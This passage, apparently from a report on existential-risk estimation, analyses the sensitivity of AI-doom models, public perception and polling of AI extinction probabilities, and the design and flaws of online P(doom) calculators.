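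The table uses Froolow's survey as an example. It replaces the average answer of all respondents with that of the self-described experts, one step at a time, starting from a total of 18.7%.

| Step, given that somebody invents AGI | All respondents | Experts | Total if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% | 19.4% |
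| Nobody deliberately sets it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 20.7% |
| It gains the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 18.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 19.5% |

Using the experts' answers for every step gives 29.6%. Froolow slightly exaggerates in attributing almost all of the gap to the disempowerment step. That step raises the total by a third, and the other five together raise it by about another fifth. Disempowerment is still clearly the step to study first.

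A modeller can also ask how much the risk estimate would change if research settled an input. Suppose the first of three independent steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, the second either 40% or 60%, and the third exactly 50%. Each averages 50%, so the mean risk is 12.5%. Settling the first step would change the estimate to 2.5% or 22.5%. Settling the second would change it only to 10% or 15%, and researching the third would not change it because its probability is already known. If all three cost the same to investigate, the research budget is best spent on the first.

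A modeller can sort a simulation's runs by their results and compare the inputs. Froolow compared runs whose total was below 3% with runs whose total was above 35%. The answers about disempowerment differed a great deal between the two groups, but the answers about incentives were much the same, so more research on incentives would reveal little about which group the world belongs to.

Testing one input at a time can mislead when inputs share a cause. In the opening example with a hidden fact behind all three steps, if one step has a 90% probability, the other two do as well, and the risk rises from 36.5% to 72.9%. A test that raised one step to 90% and left the others at their averages would give only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. Lowering the step to 10% in the same way would give 2.5% instead of the correct 0.1%.

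The analysis should also cover choices of method, because they can matter more than any input. When Froolow, at a reader's request, dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, his headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. No single step in the table above changes the estimate nearly as much. Switching between the two ways of pooling the sceptics and the concerned group changes the result sevenfold.

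The choice of average affects a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the two results. A regulator who would require a safety measure at any risk above 1% would require it whether the average is 1.8% or 12.6%. With a threshold of 5%, the regulator would require it only if the average is 12.6%.

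## How the public reads an extinction probability

Most people come across an extinction probability in a headline or a talk, without the model or survey behind it. How large it seems depends partly on its format, the period it covers and what it appears next to. Psychologists have studied these effects with more ordinary risks, such as floods and disease. When pollsters ask the public about extinction, people usually answer in words that do not translate into probabilities.

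### Formats, periods and comparisons

A risk can seem milder as a percentage than as a count of cases. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused, but 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one. The usual explanation is that a count makes people picture the violent patients. Extinction has no such group of cases, but "1 in 6" may still make people think of a die or a revolver, which "17%" does not.

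People tend to rate a risk as higher when it is written as "1 in X", so 1 in 12 seems greater than 10 in 120, although the two are equal. Sirota and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, pooled 11 comparisons with 1,131 participants and found an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations. This means that a random person shown the "1 in X" version would give a higher rating than a random person shown the other version about 62% of the time. These were medical risks, far larger than most of the figures in Ord's table, so the effect could be quite different at 1 in a million.

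In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people who read the chance of a flood over a long period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read the chance for one year. The longer period gives a bigger number for the same hazard, since a 1% annual risk comes to 26% over 30 years. A 10% risk of extinction within a decade likewise sounds more alarming than about 1% a year, and a communicator can give both figures.

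In another of their experiments, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses perceived more danger than people who had not. Nobody has photographs of an extinction, so editors have to choose a substitute, such as the skull that illustrates *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

Comparisons with familiar risks help some readers more than others. Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception in High- and Low-Numerate Individuals*, showed 257 people a scale of risks from radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. For some, the scale also gave the equivalent risk from smoking. Without the smoking figures, people who were poor with numbers had much more trouble than those who were good with them in telling high risks from low ones. With the figures, both the more and the less numerate could generally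 tell them apart.

Comparing an extinction risk to a familiar risk works only if readers know roughly how large the familiar one is. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun calls doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In a YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the probability of extinction by nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%. So LeCun's comparison could suggest a very small risk to a superforecaster and a substantial one to much of the public.

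*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports that people noticed when a number was presented as uncertain, but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and covered subjects such as migration and global warming. The findings are relevant to modellers who might leave out a range for fear of looking ignorant.

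That is a good reason to publish a range, but these were estimates of things somebody had measured. A migration figure that could be a few per cent too high is very different from an extinction risk that could be 0.1% or 25%. Readers might reasonably conclude from the second range that the experts don't know, and trust the figure less.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is one of the few attempts to measure how a live argument changes the probabilities people give. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin, who wrote the study with Soares, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

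Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered a survey before the event and 113 answered one after it. The organisers could match 89 people across the two. Both surveys asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using the bands' midpoints.

The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. In this part of the scale, the median can only move in jumps of 20 points, and it jumps as soon as enough people cross one boundary. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

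| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers most, which makes sense if their first answers were mostly guesses. It also fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that people with settled views hardly changed them after 50 to 100 hours of work. The drop among experts comes from two people. The organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, so an hour of new material may also have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

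The audience was self-selected, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so their answers are weak evidence of how a hostile or indifferent audience would respond. Another 40 people took the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people would be 4.4 points (6.4 × 89/129).

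Without a control group, the study cannot show how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him, and the second survey repeated the questions from an hour earlier, so its purpose was fairly obvious. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. A stronger test would assign people at random to this talk or to one on another subject, and survey them again some months later. The study shows only that a sympathetic audience gave higher numbers straight after the event.

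The 70% is also a conditional probability. Suppose a listener leaves believing that there is a 20% chance that companies really will proceed unimpeded, a 70% risk if they do, and a 5% risk if they don't. That listener's overall estimate is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%.

A headline that gives the 70% without the condition would make this person sound almost four times as pessimistic.

### Experiments with headlines

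Critics of existential warnings often argue that they distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Across three experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

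The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout. The experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard study because the researchers decided who saw which headlines. But it measured only what people reported soon after reading, and the distraction argument is also about newspaper space and lawmakers' time, which a survey experiment cannot measure.

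The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of these risks, has tested articles and videos on American and Dutch participants. Its researchers asked people what might cause human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and asked again. More people named AI the second time, possibly only because they had just read or watched something about it. The answers also don't show whether a person thinks the risk is 1% or 50%.

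### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a single estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI reached a mass audience. According to the L.A. Times, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with him and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, but gave no model to support the figure.

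The figure soon changed as others repeated it. The L.A. Times summary shortened Hubinger's period to "this decade", perhaps because the writer confused it with Coxon's deadline. Scribner wrote for the news site Axios that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity, a phrase that could describe one in a billion as well as ten per cent.

Scribner also included a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by 2030. That number comes from the Delphi study, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The chart's title uses the phrase "catastrophic harm", but the article is about AI killing everyone, and a hurried reader could easily take 21.5% as the chance of extinction.

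Scribner warned readers that no scientific method can determine the odds, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling." Hinton's own figure, 10–20%, appears just above that remark. Readers therefore got a number and a reason to distrust it from the same person, but nothing to help them decide how much weight to give the number.

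### What the pollsters asked

Several polls followed within three weeks. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw no risk and 15% had no opinion, according to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*.

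YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which is far milder than ending humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

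Earlier polls had used different questions. In autumn 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

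| Poll | Date | People | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Autumn 2025 | US adults | How likely it is that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
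| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

These three comparisons use real poll figures, but none measures a change in opinion. Someone who wanted to show that the warnings had frightened the public could cite a rise from The Argument's 27% in June to Politico's 63% in September, or a ten-point rise from YouGov's 53% in 2025 to the same Politico figure. A sceptic could count only Politico's top two answers, 37%, and report that fear had fallen by 16 points from YouGov's figure.

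The questions differ too much for the polls to be compared directly. A person can believe that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it likely, and can be very concerned about something with a 2% chance of happening. Quinnipiac's 73% is ten points higher than Politico's 63%, but far more of Politico's respondents gave no answer. Among people who did answer, the figure is 74% in both polls. This is probably a coincidence, since one poll asked about risk and the other about concern.

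Repeated questions give a better idea of change. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked the same question in August and again in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a March question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had hardly changed. Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction could still have risen.

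YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned, and in November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. A late 2024 poll with nearly the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36%.

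YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the 2023 answers with newer ones. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. A national average would hide this split. The two sets of answers are three years apart, so most of the rise among liberals could have come before Hubinger wrote anything.

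Even two well-timed, identical polls could not isolate the effect of his 10%. Within the same few days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and people were still reading about the AI agents that had hacked another company. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news about a slowdown. To measure the effect of the number itself, a pollster would have to show a random half of the respondents a warning with the number and the other half the same warning without it.

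### Words without probabilities

News reports made the Politico result sound firmer than it was. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". By that wording the figure should be 78%, because people who see a very small risk also think it could happen. Landymore used the headline "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI", but the 63% includes everyone who called the risk moderate, and they may not be terrified.

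"Moderate" doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The table converts the answers to Politico's poll into numbers in two invented but defensible ways. The first assumes that people use the words as they might for the weather, and the second that they use them as an engineer might for a disaster, where even a 1% chance is a lot. The averages leave out the 15% of respondents with no opinion.

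| Answer | Share of adults | Weather reading | Disaster reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 90% |
| Significant | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 26% | 20% | 1% |
| Very small | 15% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| None | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Median** | | 20% | 1% |
| **Mean** | | 37% | 21% |

The median differs twentyfold between the two readings, even though the answers are the same. The mean changes less, because the people who are almost certain account for about half of it in the first reading and nearly nine tenths in the second. Respondents probably use different scales, so no single conversion from words to numbers would be right for all of them. For example, someone who agrees with Ord's 10% estimate for AI might tick either "significant" or "moderate".

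Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they describe probabilities to the public in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested the panel's phrases in 24 countries and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the panel meant. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought people's readings closer to the intended ones. Pollsters could also print a range beside each answer, although the ranges might influence what people choose.

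Comparing answers across threats is more informative than any one percentage, because people use phrases like "somewhat likely" loosely. In the same YouGov survey, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 44% thought so of AI, and 25% thought so of an alien invasion. Since a quarter of people gave that answer about aliens, the 44% for AI cannot mean that nearly half the country expects to die that way.

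The name of the threat can also matter. In another YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI at the same time, but it is lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI in April 2023. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, or people may find a named threat easier to imagine, as the AI researchers seemed to when a question mentioned loss of control.

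A high answer doesn't show that the issue matters much to a voter, either. In The Argument's poll, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 5% listed AI. These figures are too rounded to show a clear difference between the groups. Jain concludes that the 25% don't care, but some of them may have ranked AI third, or thought extinction likely but too distant to affect their vote.

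## How public calculators of existential risk are built

A risk calculator is a web tool that turns a user's own answers, usually entered with sliders, into a risk figure. It lets people change the assumptions behind an extinction probability, which they cannot do when they read one in a headline. Individuals and small teams have built most public calculators, using the same arithmetic as the models in earlier sections.

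### Chains of sliders

The simplest calculators multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. Michael Noetel's calculator opens with Carlsmith's probabilities filled in and shows the result as a Sankey chart, in which the width of each band represents the probability of an outcome.

The MTAIR project put its version of Carlsmith's argument online, and *A model based approach to AI existential risk* guides users through it. The model's first page has a slider for each of the six steps and shows the running product. Users can view the answers Carlsmith's reviewers gave and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

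Suppose a user enters the answers below. The last column gives the final result if the user raises only that row's slider by ten percentage points.

| Slider | Answer | Product so far | Final result with ten points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 90% | 90% | 6.9% |
| Incentives | 85% | 77% | 6.9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 38% | 7.4% |
| High-impact failure | 60% | 23% | 7.2% |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
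| Catastrophe | 90% | 6.2% | 6.9% |

The original answers give 6.2%. Doubling disempowerment to 60% doubles the result to 12.4%, and lowering it to the superforecasters' 5% cuts the result to 1.0%. Moving this slider ten points changes the result three times as much as moving timelines ten points. In any chain, the lowest slider has the largest effect per point, even if the user is surest about that answer, because each point is multiplied by the product of all the other sliders.

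The AI Risk Calculator is for people with less background. Jha explains in *I Measured Existential AI Risk To See If It's Real* that he built it after five weeks of reading had shaken his belief that humanity would get through the arrival of advanced AI. Users adjust sliders and "gates" for when AI becomes smarter than people, how fast it improves, whether it can deceive and whether people stay in control. The calculator, which includes citations for further reading, multiplies these assumptions to give the chance that AI could do "Very Bad Things that humans couldn't stop". That phrase could mean anything from a damaging accident to extinction, so two users with the same result may have different events in mind.

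### Trees and flowcharts

*Map of AI futures* introduces an interactive flowchart with several routes to good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes. Users set a conditional probability at each question, and charts show the total probability of each type of outcome. Clicking on a point in the flowchart recalculates the probabilities on the assumption that the world has already reached it. The author has stopped developing the tool for lack of time and energy, but published the code so that other people can change the questions.

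One user's answers produced an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, with the rest ambiguous. The user's direct estimates were 10% for extinction and 88% for utopia. Either the user's beliefs were inconsistent, or the flowchart left out the paths by which the user expected a good outcome. The user suspected missing paths but had not yet worked out where the two models differed.

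Another user wanted the chance of solving alignment to depend on whether developers had first paused. Suppose that chance is 60% after a pause and 20% without one, and the chance of a pause is 30%. The overall chance of solving alignment is then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. A tool with a single slider for alignment gives the right result if the user sets it to 32%. But if the user later raises the chance of a pause to 80%, the correct figure becomes 52% while the slider stays at 32%, so the tool leaves out the main benefit of pausing.

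The most elaborate recent tool came out of the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme of volunteer research projects. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tree that splits the future into kinds of world. It multiplies the risk in each kind of world by that world's probability and adds the results, the same formula that Ord and colleagues used for arguments that may be flawed. For example, if someone gives a 70% chance to worlds where AI makes the catastrophe more likely, and puts the risk at 20% in those worlds and 2% in the others, the total risk is 14.6%. The tree then divides the AI worlds by whether most of the danger comes from one system or many. It divides the single-system worlds by whether the system has an internal model of the catastrophe, and then by whether the system expects the catastrophe to happen.

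The project's second post, also titled *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes the branches as "independent and mutually exclusive". Two possible events cannot be both independent and mutually exclusive, because learning that one happened would rule out the other. The formula requires only that the branches be mutually exclusive and cover every case.

Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept. As a result, several branches have little to do with what people argue about. Commenters saw no point in asking whether an AI system has a model of the catastrophe. They wanted questions about how fast AI will advance, whether current alignment methods will keep working, and whether governments will agree to a ban. Herrington replied that the disputed branch separates systems that know what they are doing from simple ones, such as a missile detector that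 can trigger retaliation. Dividing up the worlds did help the team take more seriously the possibility that a powerful, otherwise aligned system causes a catastrophe by mistake.

The tool can also compare two people's answers and show which disagreements affect their totals most. In Herrington's example, one person raises their risk for worlds with many dangerous AI systems from 10% to another person's 15%. Their total rises by 2.2 percentage points, which implies that they give such worlds a probability of about 44% (2.2/5). Agreeing on a point can also push the totals further apart, because a pessimist who adopts an opponent's higher risk on that point ends up with an even higher total.

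### Calculators for setting priorities

Some tools estimate what a person could do about the risk. One, for people considering technical work on AI safety, treats that work as a race to make AGI safe before it arrives. Users enter their beliefs about AGI, how likely safety research is to succeed, and how much they would speed it up. The maker calls the tool a work in progress and says it wrongly assumes that progress in AI does not affect progress in safety.

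In an early version, raising the chance that safety research would work also raised the probability of doom. Setting that chance to zero made doom impossible. A user reported this, and the maker found that the formula left out the cases where nobody can make AGI safe. In simplified form, let s be the chance that a solution exists and d the chance that it comes too late if it does. The mistake and the correction are

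wrong: P(doom) = s × d
right: P(doom) = (1 − s) + s × d.

If d is 60%, raising s from 50% to 90% raises the wrong figure from 30% to 54% but lowers the correct one from 80% to 64%. The maker fixed the formula and said the mistake had not affected the final estimate of a person's impact, which is plausible because a researcher can only make a difference where a solution exists.

Other calculators model disasters that humanity survives. One pair estimates the chance that our descendants eventually settle other star systems, which the maker treats as the point where their future is secure. The simpler one is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to any other state depends only on the current state. The states include a preindustrial society, an industrial one, a dangerous period like today's, extinction and success.

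A smaller version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let s be the chance that the world goes from its present state to success, c the chance that civilisation collapses, and r the chance that it recovers to a state like today's. Every other path leads to extinction. The overall chance of success is

P = s + c × r × P, so P = s / (1 − c × r).

With s at 50%, c at 30% and r at 80%, the chance of success, P, is 66%. After a collapse, it falls to r × P, or 53%. A collapse therefore does 20% (1 − r) as much damage to the long-term future as extinction would. If the user lowers r to 40%, this share rises to 60%, and preventing a collapse becomes three times as important relative to preventing extinction. In an early run with the maker's own guesses, a fall to a preindustrial state reduced the chance of success from 52% to 23%, which is 56% as bad as extinction.

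The Markov chain gives every rebuilt civilisation the same prospects, although later ones would find less coal and oil. The maker's fuller calculator accounts for this, but it needs about 65 inputs, and users must be able to run Python code. A single run can take several minutes, which makes a Monte Carlo simulation impractical. Neither calculator models AI separately. When the maker released them, the simpler one was largely finished, and the maker expected to have little time to improve the fuller one.

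Even a short formula can have the wrong answer printed beside it. Homo Deus Lab's *Civilization Self-Destruction* multiplies the chances of surviving five hazards. With risks per century of 10% for nuclear war, 5% for AI, 3% for biological weapons, 5% for climate change and 1% for nanotechnology, it puts the chance of surviving ten centuries at about 44%. By its own formula, the chance of surviving one century is

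0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 78%,

and the chance of surviving ten is 0.78^10, or about 8%.

### Defaults, ranges and periods

Each slider has a default value, and a user with no firm opinion may leave it near that value. The career calculator assumes by default that an organisation does 5% of all safety work and that a new employee speeds up the organisation's work by 1%, which speeds up the whole field by 0.05%. The maker chose 5% because there were around ten such organisations, with more likely to follow, and 1% because a new employee would be only slightly better than the next candidate. One user thought both defaults were too high, while other people had told the maker they were too low. The maker admitted to not knowing what they should be.

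Setting every input to 50% is not neutral, because the result depends on how the calculator combines the inputs. The doom map's reset button does this, and the total is then 50%, because the tree takes a weighted average of the risks. In a tool that multiplies a chain of six sliders, the same setting gives 1.6%. A user with no opinions would therefore get very different estimates of catastrophe from the two tools.

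The doom map also has preset answers for prominent people. An AI system estimated these answers from public statements, and Herrington warns that the people have not endorsed them. Globaia applied a stricter rule to *How It Could Go*, which displays published estimates without calculating new ones, and removed every figure it could not trace to the person's own words.

Decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. The MTAIR tour has an example result of 0.37% and gives the median among Carlsmith's reviewers as 9.15%. Yet the curve the model fits to those reviewers' answers implies an even chance that an expert's total estimate is below 1%. The curve is probably lower because the model mixes different reviewers' answers, as Froolow's simulation did. The full calculator of collapse and recovery gave the value of saving one person's life, as a share of the loss from extinction, to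 two significant figures, but its maker's pessimistic and optimistic inputs produced answers more than twenty times apart.

A range describes the user's view better than a single estimate does. In the worked example, the estimate is 6.2%, but lowering all six sliders by ten points gives 1.9%, and raising them all by ten gives 16%. The doom map can calculate this kind of worst-case range. It can also run a Monte Carlo simulation, which Herrington generally recommends, treating the ends of each input's range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The simulation draws each input independently, so the resulting range will be too narrow if the user's errors are mostly in the same direction.

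Several tools leave the period to the user. *About P(doom) calculator* describes its result as the probability that AI leads to "a catastrophic outcome for humanity", and gives no date. In the MTAIR model, the usual period is "by 2070", but users can assume a different one, and the model cannot check whether they used the same period for all six answers. On the doom map, the period and the catastrophe are text labels, so replacing "30 years" with "10 years", or "existential catastrophe" with "a bioweapon gets deployed", changes none of the numbers.

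Globaia marks which of four questions each published figure answers, and converts figures that have an end date to a yearly risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100 becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, compared with the 1 in 10,000 that Globaia gives as the tolerated risk for an existing dam. Globaia does not convert the 10% median from the latest survey of AI researchers, because the survey question had no time limit.

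### Inputs and findings

The makers mainly argue that people can discuss a model's individual inputs more productively than its overall risk estimate. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* cites a decades-long deadlock among 22 organisations over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After using a model to discuss particular assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 agreed on a plan that later became law. However, nobody can study a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage the way people can study oil platforms and the marine life around them. Two people can therefore agree on every step in a model of AI risk and still disagree as much as before about the probabilities.

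Splitting a question does not always make it easier. Users of an older career calculator have to estimate the total risk from AI and the share of bad outcomes that doubling the number of safety researchers would prevent. One user complained of being confused about those two questions instead of the original one. One of the makers agreed that they were hard, but found it easier to guess a reasonable range for them.

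In *Are we locked into P(doom)*, a member of the doom map project makes the more basic objection that the team was assigning probabilities to claims about "dangerous" or "misaligned" AI before agreeing what those words meant, and that such numbers are only intuitions in mathematical form. The post proposes its own calculator, which multiplies the chance that dangerous conditions in the world can change, the chance that AI is able to change them, and the chance that they worsen faster than people can correct them. The post defines its terms more carefully, but the objection still applies to its calculator. The post argues that AI is already causing harm, and a user who agrees will put the first two factors near 100%, so the result will be almost exactly what that user enters for the third.

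A set of sliders cannot measure existential risk, although Jha's title claims that he "measured" it. The developer of another calculator, in which users draw their own AND and OR diagrams, says that a tool for expressing beliefs must be able to produce any conclusion, however absurd, and that its output is not evidence. The same is true of the results from all these calculators. A calculator can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, as it may have done for the user whose 88% chance of utopia came out as 1.1%, but it cannot show which of those beliefs is wrong.

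### A checklist for judging a calculator

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, judged methods of estimating existential hazards by their rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. Anyone can check much of this for a public calculator in a few minutes.

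- Write the event, the period and the conditions in one sentence. If the page does not supply all three, the result has no fixed meaning.
- Write down your own answers before looking at the defaults.
- Move each slider to 0% and then to 100%. The result should move in the right direction and end at a sensible value.
- Work out one result by hand from the stated formula.
- Change an early answer and ask whether it should change your later ones. If so, you have to adjust them yourself.
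- Think of a route to catastrophe that the tool leaves out. An independent missing route with a 3% chance would raise a result of 5% to 7.9%.
- Enter the lowest and highest answers you could defend, and quote the range.
- Find out who made the tool, what they campaign for, where any preset answers come from, and when somebody last updated it.

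## Whether risk calculators change understanding or decisions

Nobody seems to have tested an existential-risk calculator on its users. A search in October 2026 found no trial, no survey of people before and after they used one, and no figures on how many people use these tools or what they enter. The clearest case of someone learning from a calculator is Jha, who writes that he educated himself about AI while building his own.

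The closest thing to user data comes from a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI risk matters. In a discussion under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, its maker says that users can rate replies on a scale that ends at "completely changed my mind". The ratings are hard to interpret. Some people gave 0 out of 10 because they already agreed, and a couple of AI safety researchers gave positive ratings although they presumably had no doubts to begin with. The maker worries most that people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The maker would learn more by asking users for a probability before and after the conversation.

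Researchers have studied tools for ordinary risks, such as infection, heart disease and floods, much more thoroughly than tools for existential risk. Their results depend on which outcome they measured. A tool can help users remember the figure, form a more accurate belief about the risk, intend to act differently, or act differently, and it can achieve one of these without the others. The search found plenty of evidence on beliefs, intentions and behaviour, but little on recall.

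### Beliefs about the risk

During the pandemic, American researchers ran a website that mapped the chance that at least one person at a gathering had COVID-19. If the guests are a random sample of local people, the formula for a risk over many years also gives this chance, once the annual risk is replaced by the share of people infected and the number of years by the number of guests. With 1% of people infected, the chance is 18% for 20 guests, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

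*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a quiz that the researchers added to the site. Users guessed the exposure risk at four places in their own area, from a coffee shop with 20 people to a graduation ceremony with 1,000. The average guess among 4,841 people was only 2.5 percentage points too low, but many individual guesses were far too high or far too low. People tended to guess too high for 20 people and too low for 100 and 1,000. They had come to the site looking for information about the risk, and the right answers were on another page.

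Feedback can correct such errors for at least a few weeks. *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with 735 Americans that combined local figures with an imagination exercise. Bates describes the four groups in *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*. The first group imagined hosting a dinner party for friends and relatives, whom they named. In the scenario, a guest coughed at the table and later tested positive, and the host had to call everyone. The second group imagined the same thing happening to a stranger, the third got a story about rabbits that felt ill after eating spoiled produce, and the fourth did no imagination exercise.

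Participants then guessed the chance of meeting an infected person in local groups of 5 to 500 people and learned how far off they were. The more the answer surprised them, the more their sense of the risk changed, and the surprise had a larger effect when they had first imagined a COVID-19 scenario. The changes persisted one to three weeks later and lasted best among people who had imagined their own friends. *Risks real and imagined* (2021) reports that, relative to the control conditions, the personal scenario raised older adults' sense of risk more than younger adults'. Because the groups differed in what they imagined, comparing them gives better evidence about the value of the scenario than about the value of the figures.

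*Personalized feedback about immunity corrects risk misestimation and motivates vaccination* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared personal feedback with a widely used message from a national public health organisation. The feedback told people how well protected they were likely to be against COVID-19. In a sample of 882, it brought perceived risk closer to the real risk, with an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The public health message had almost no effect (−0.03). The changes in belief lasted two months.

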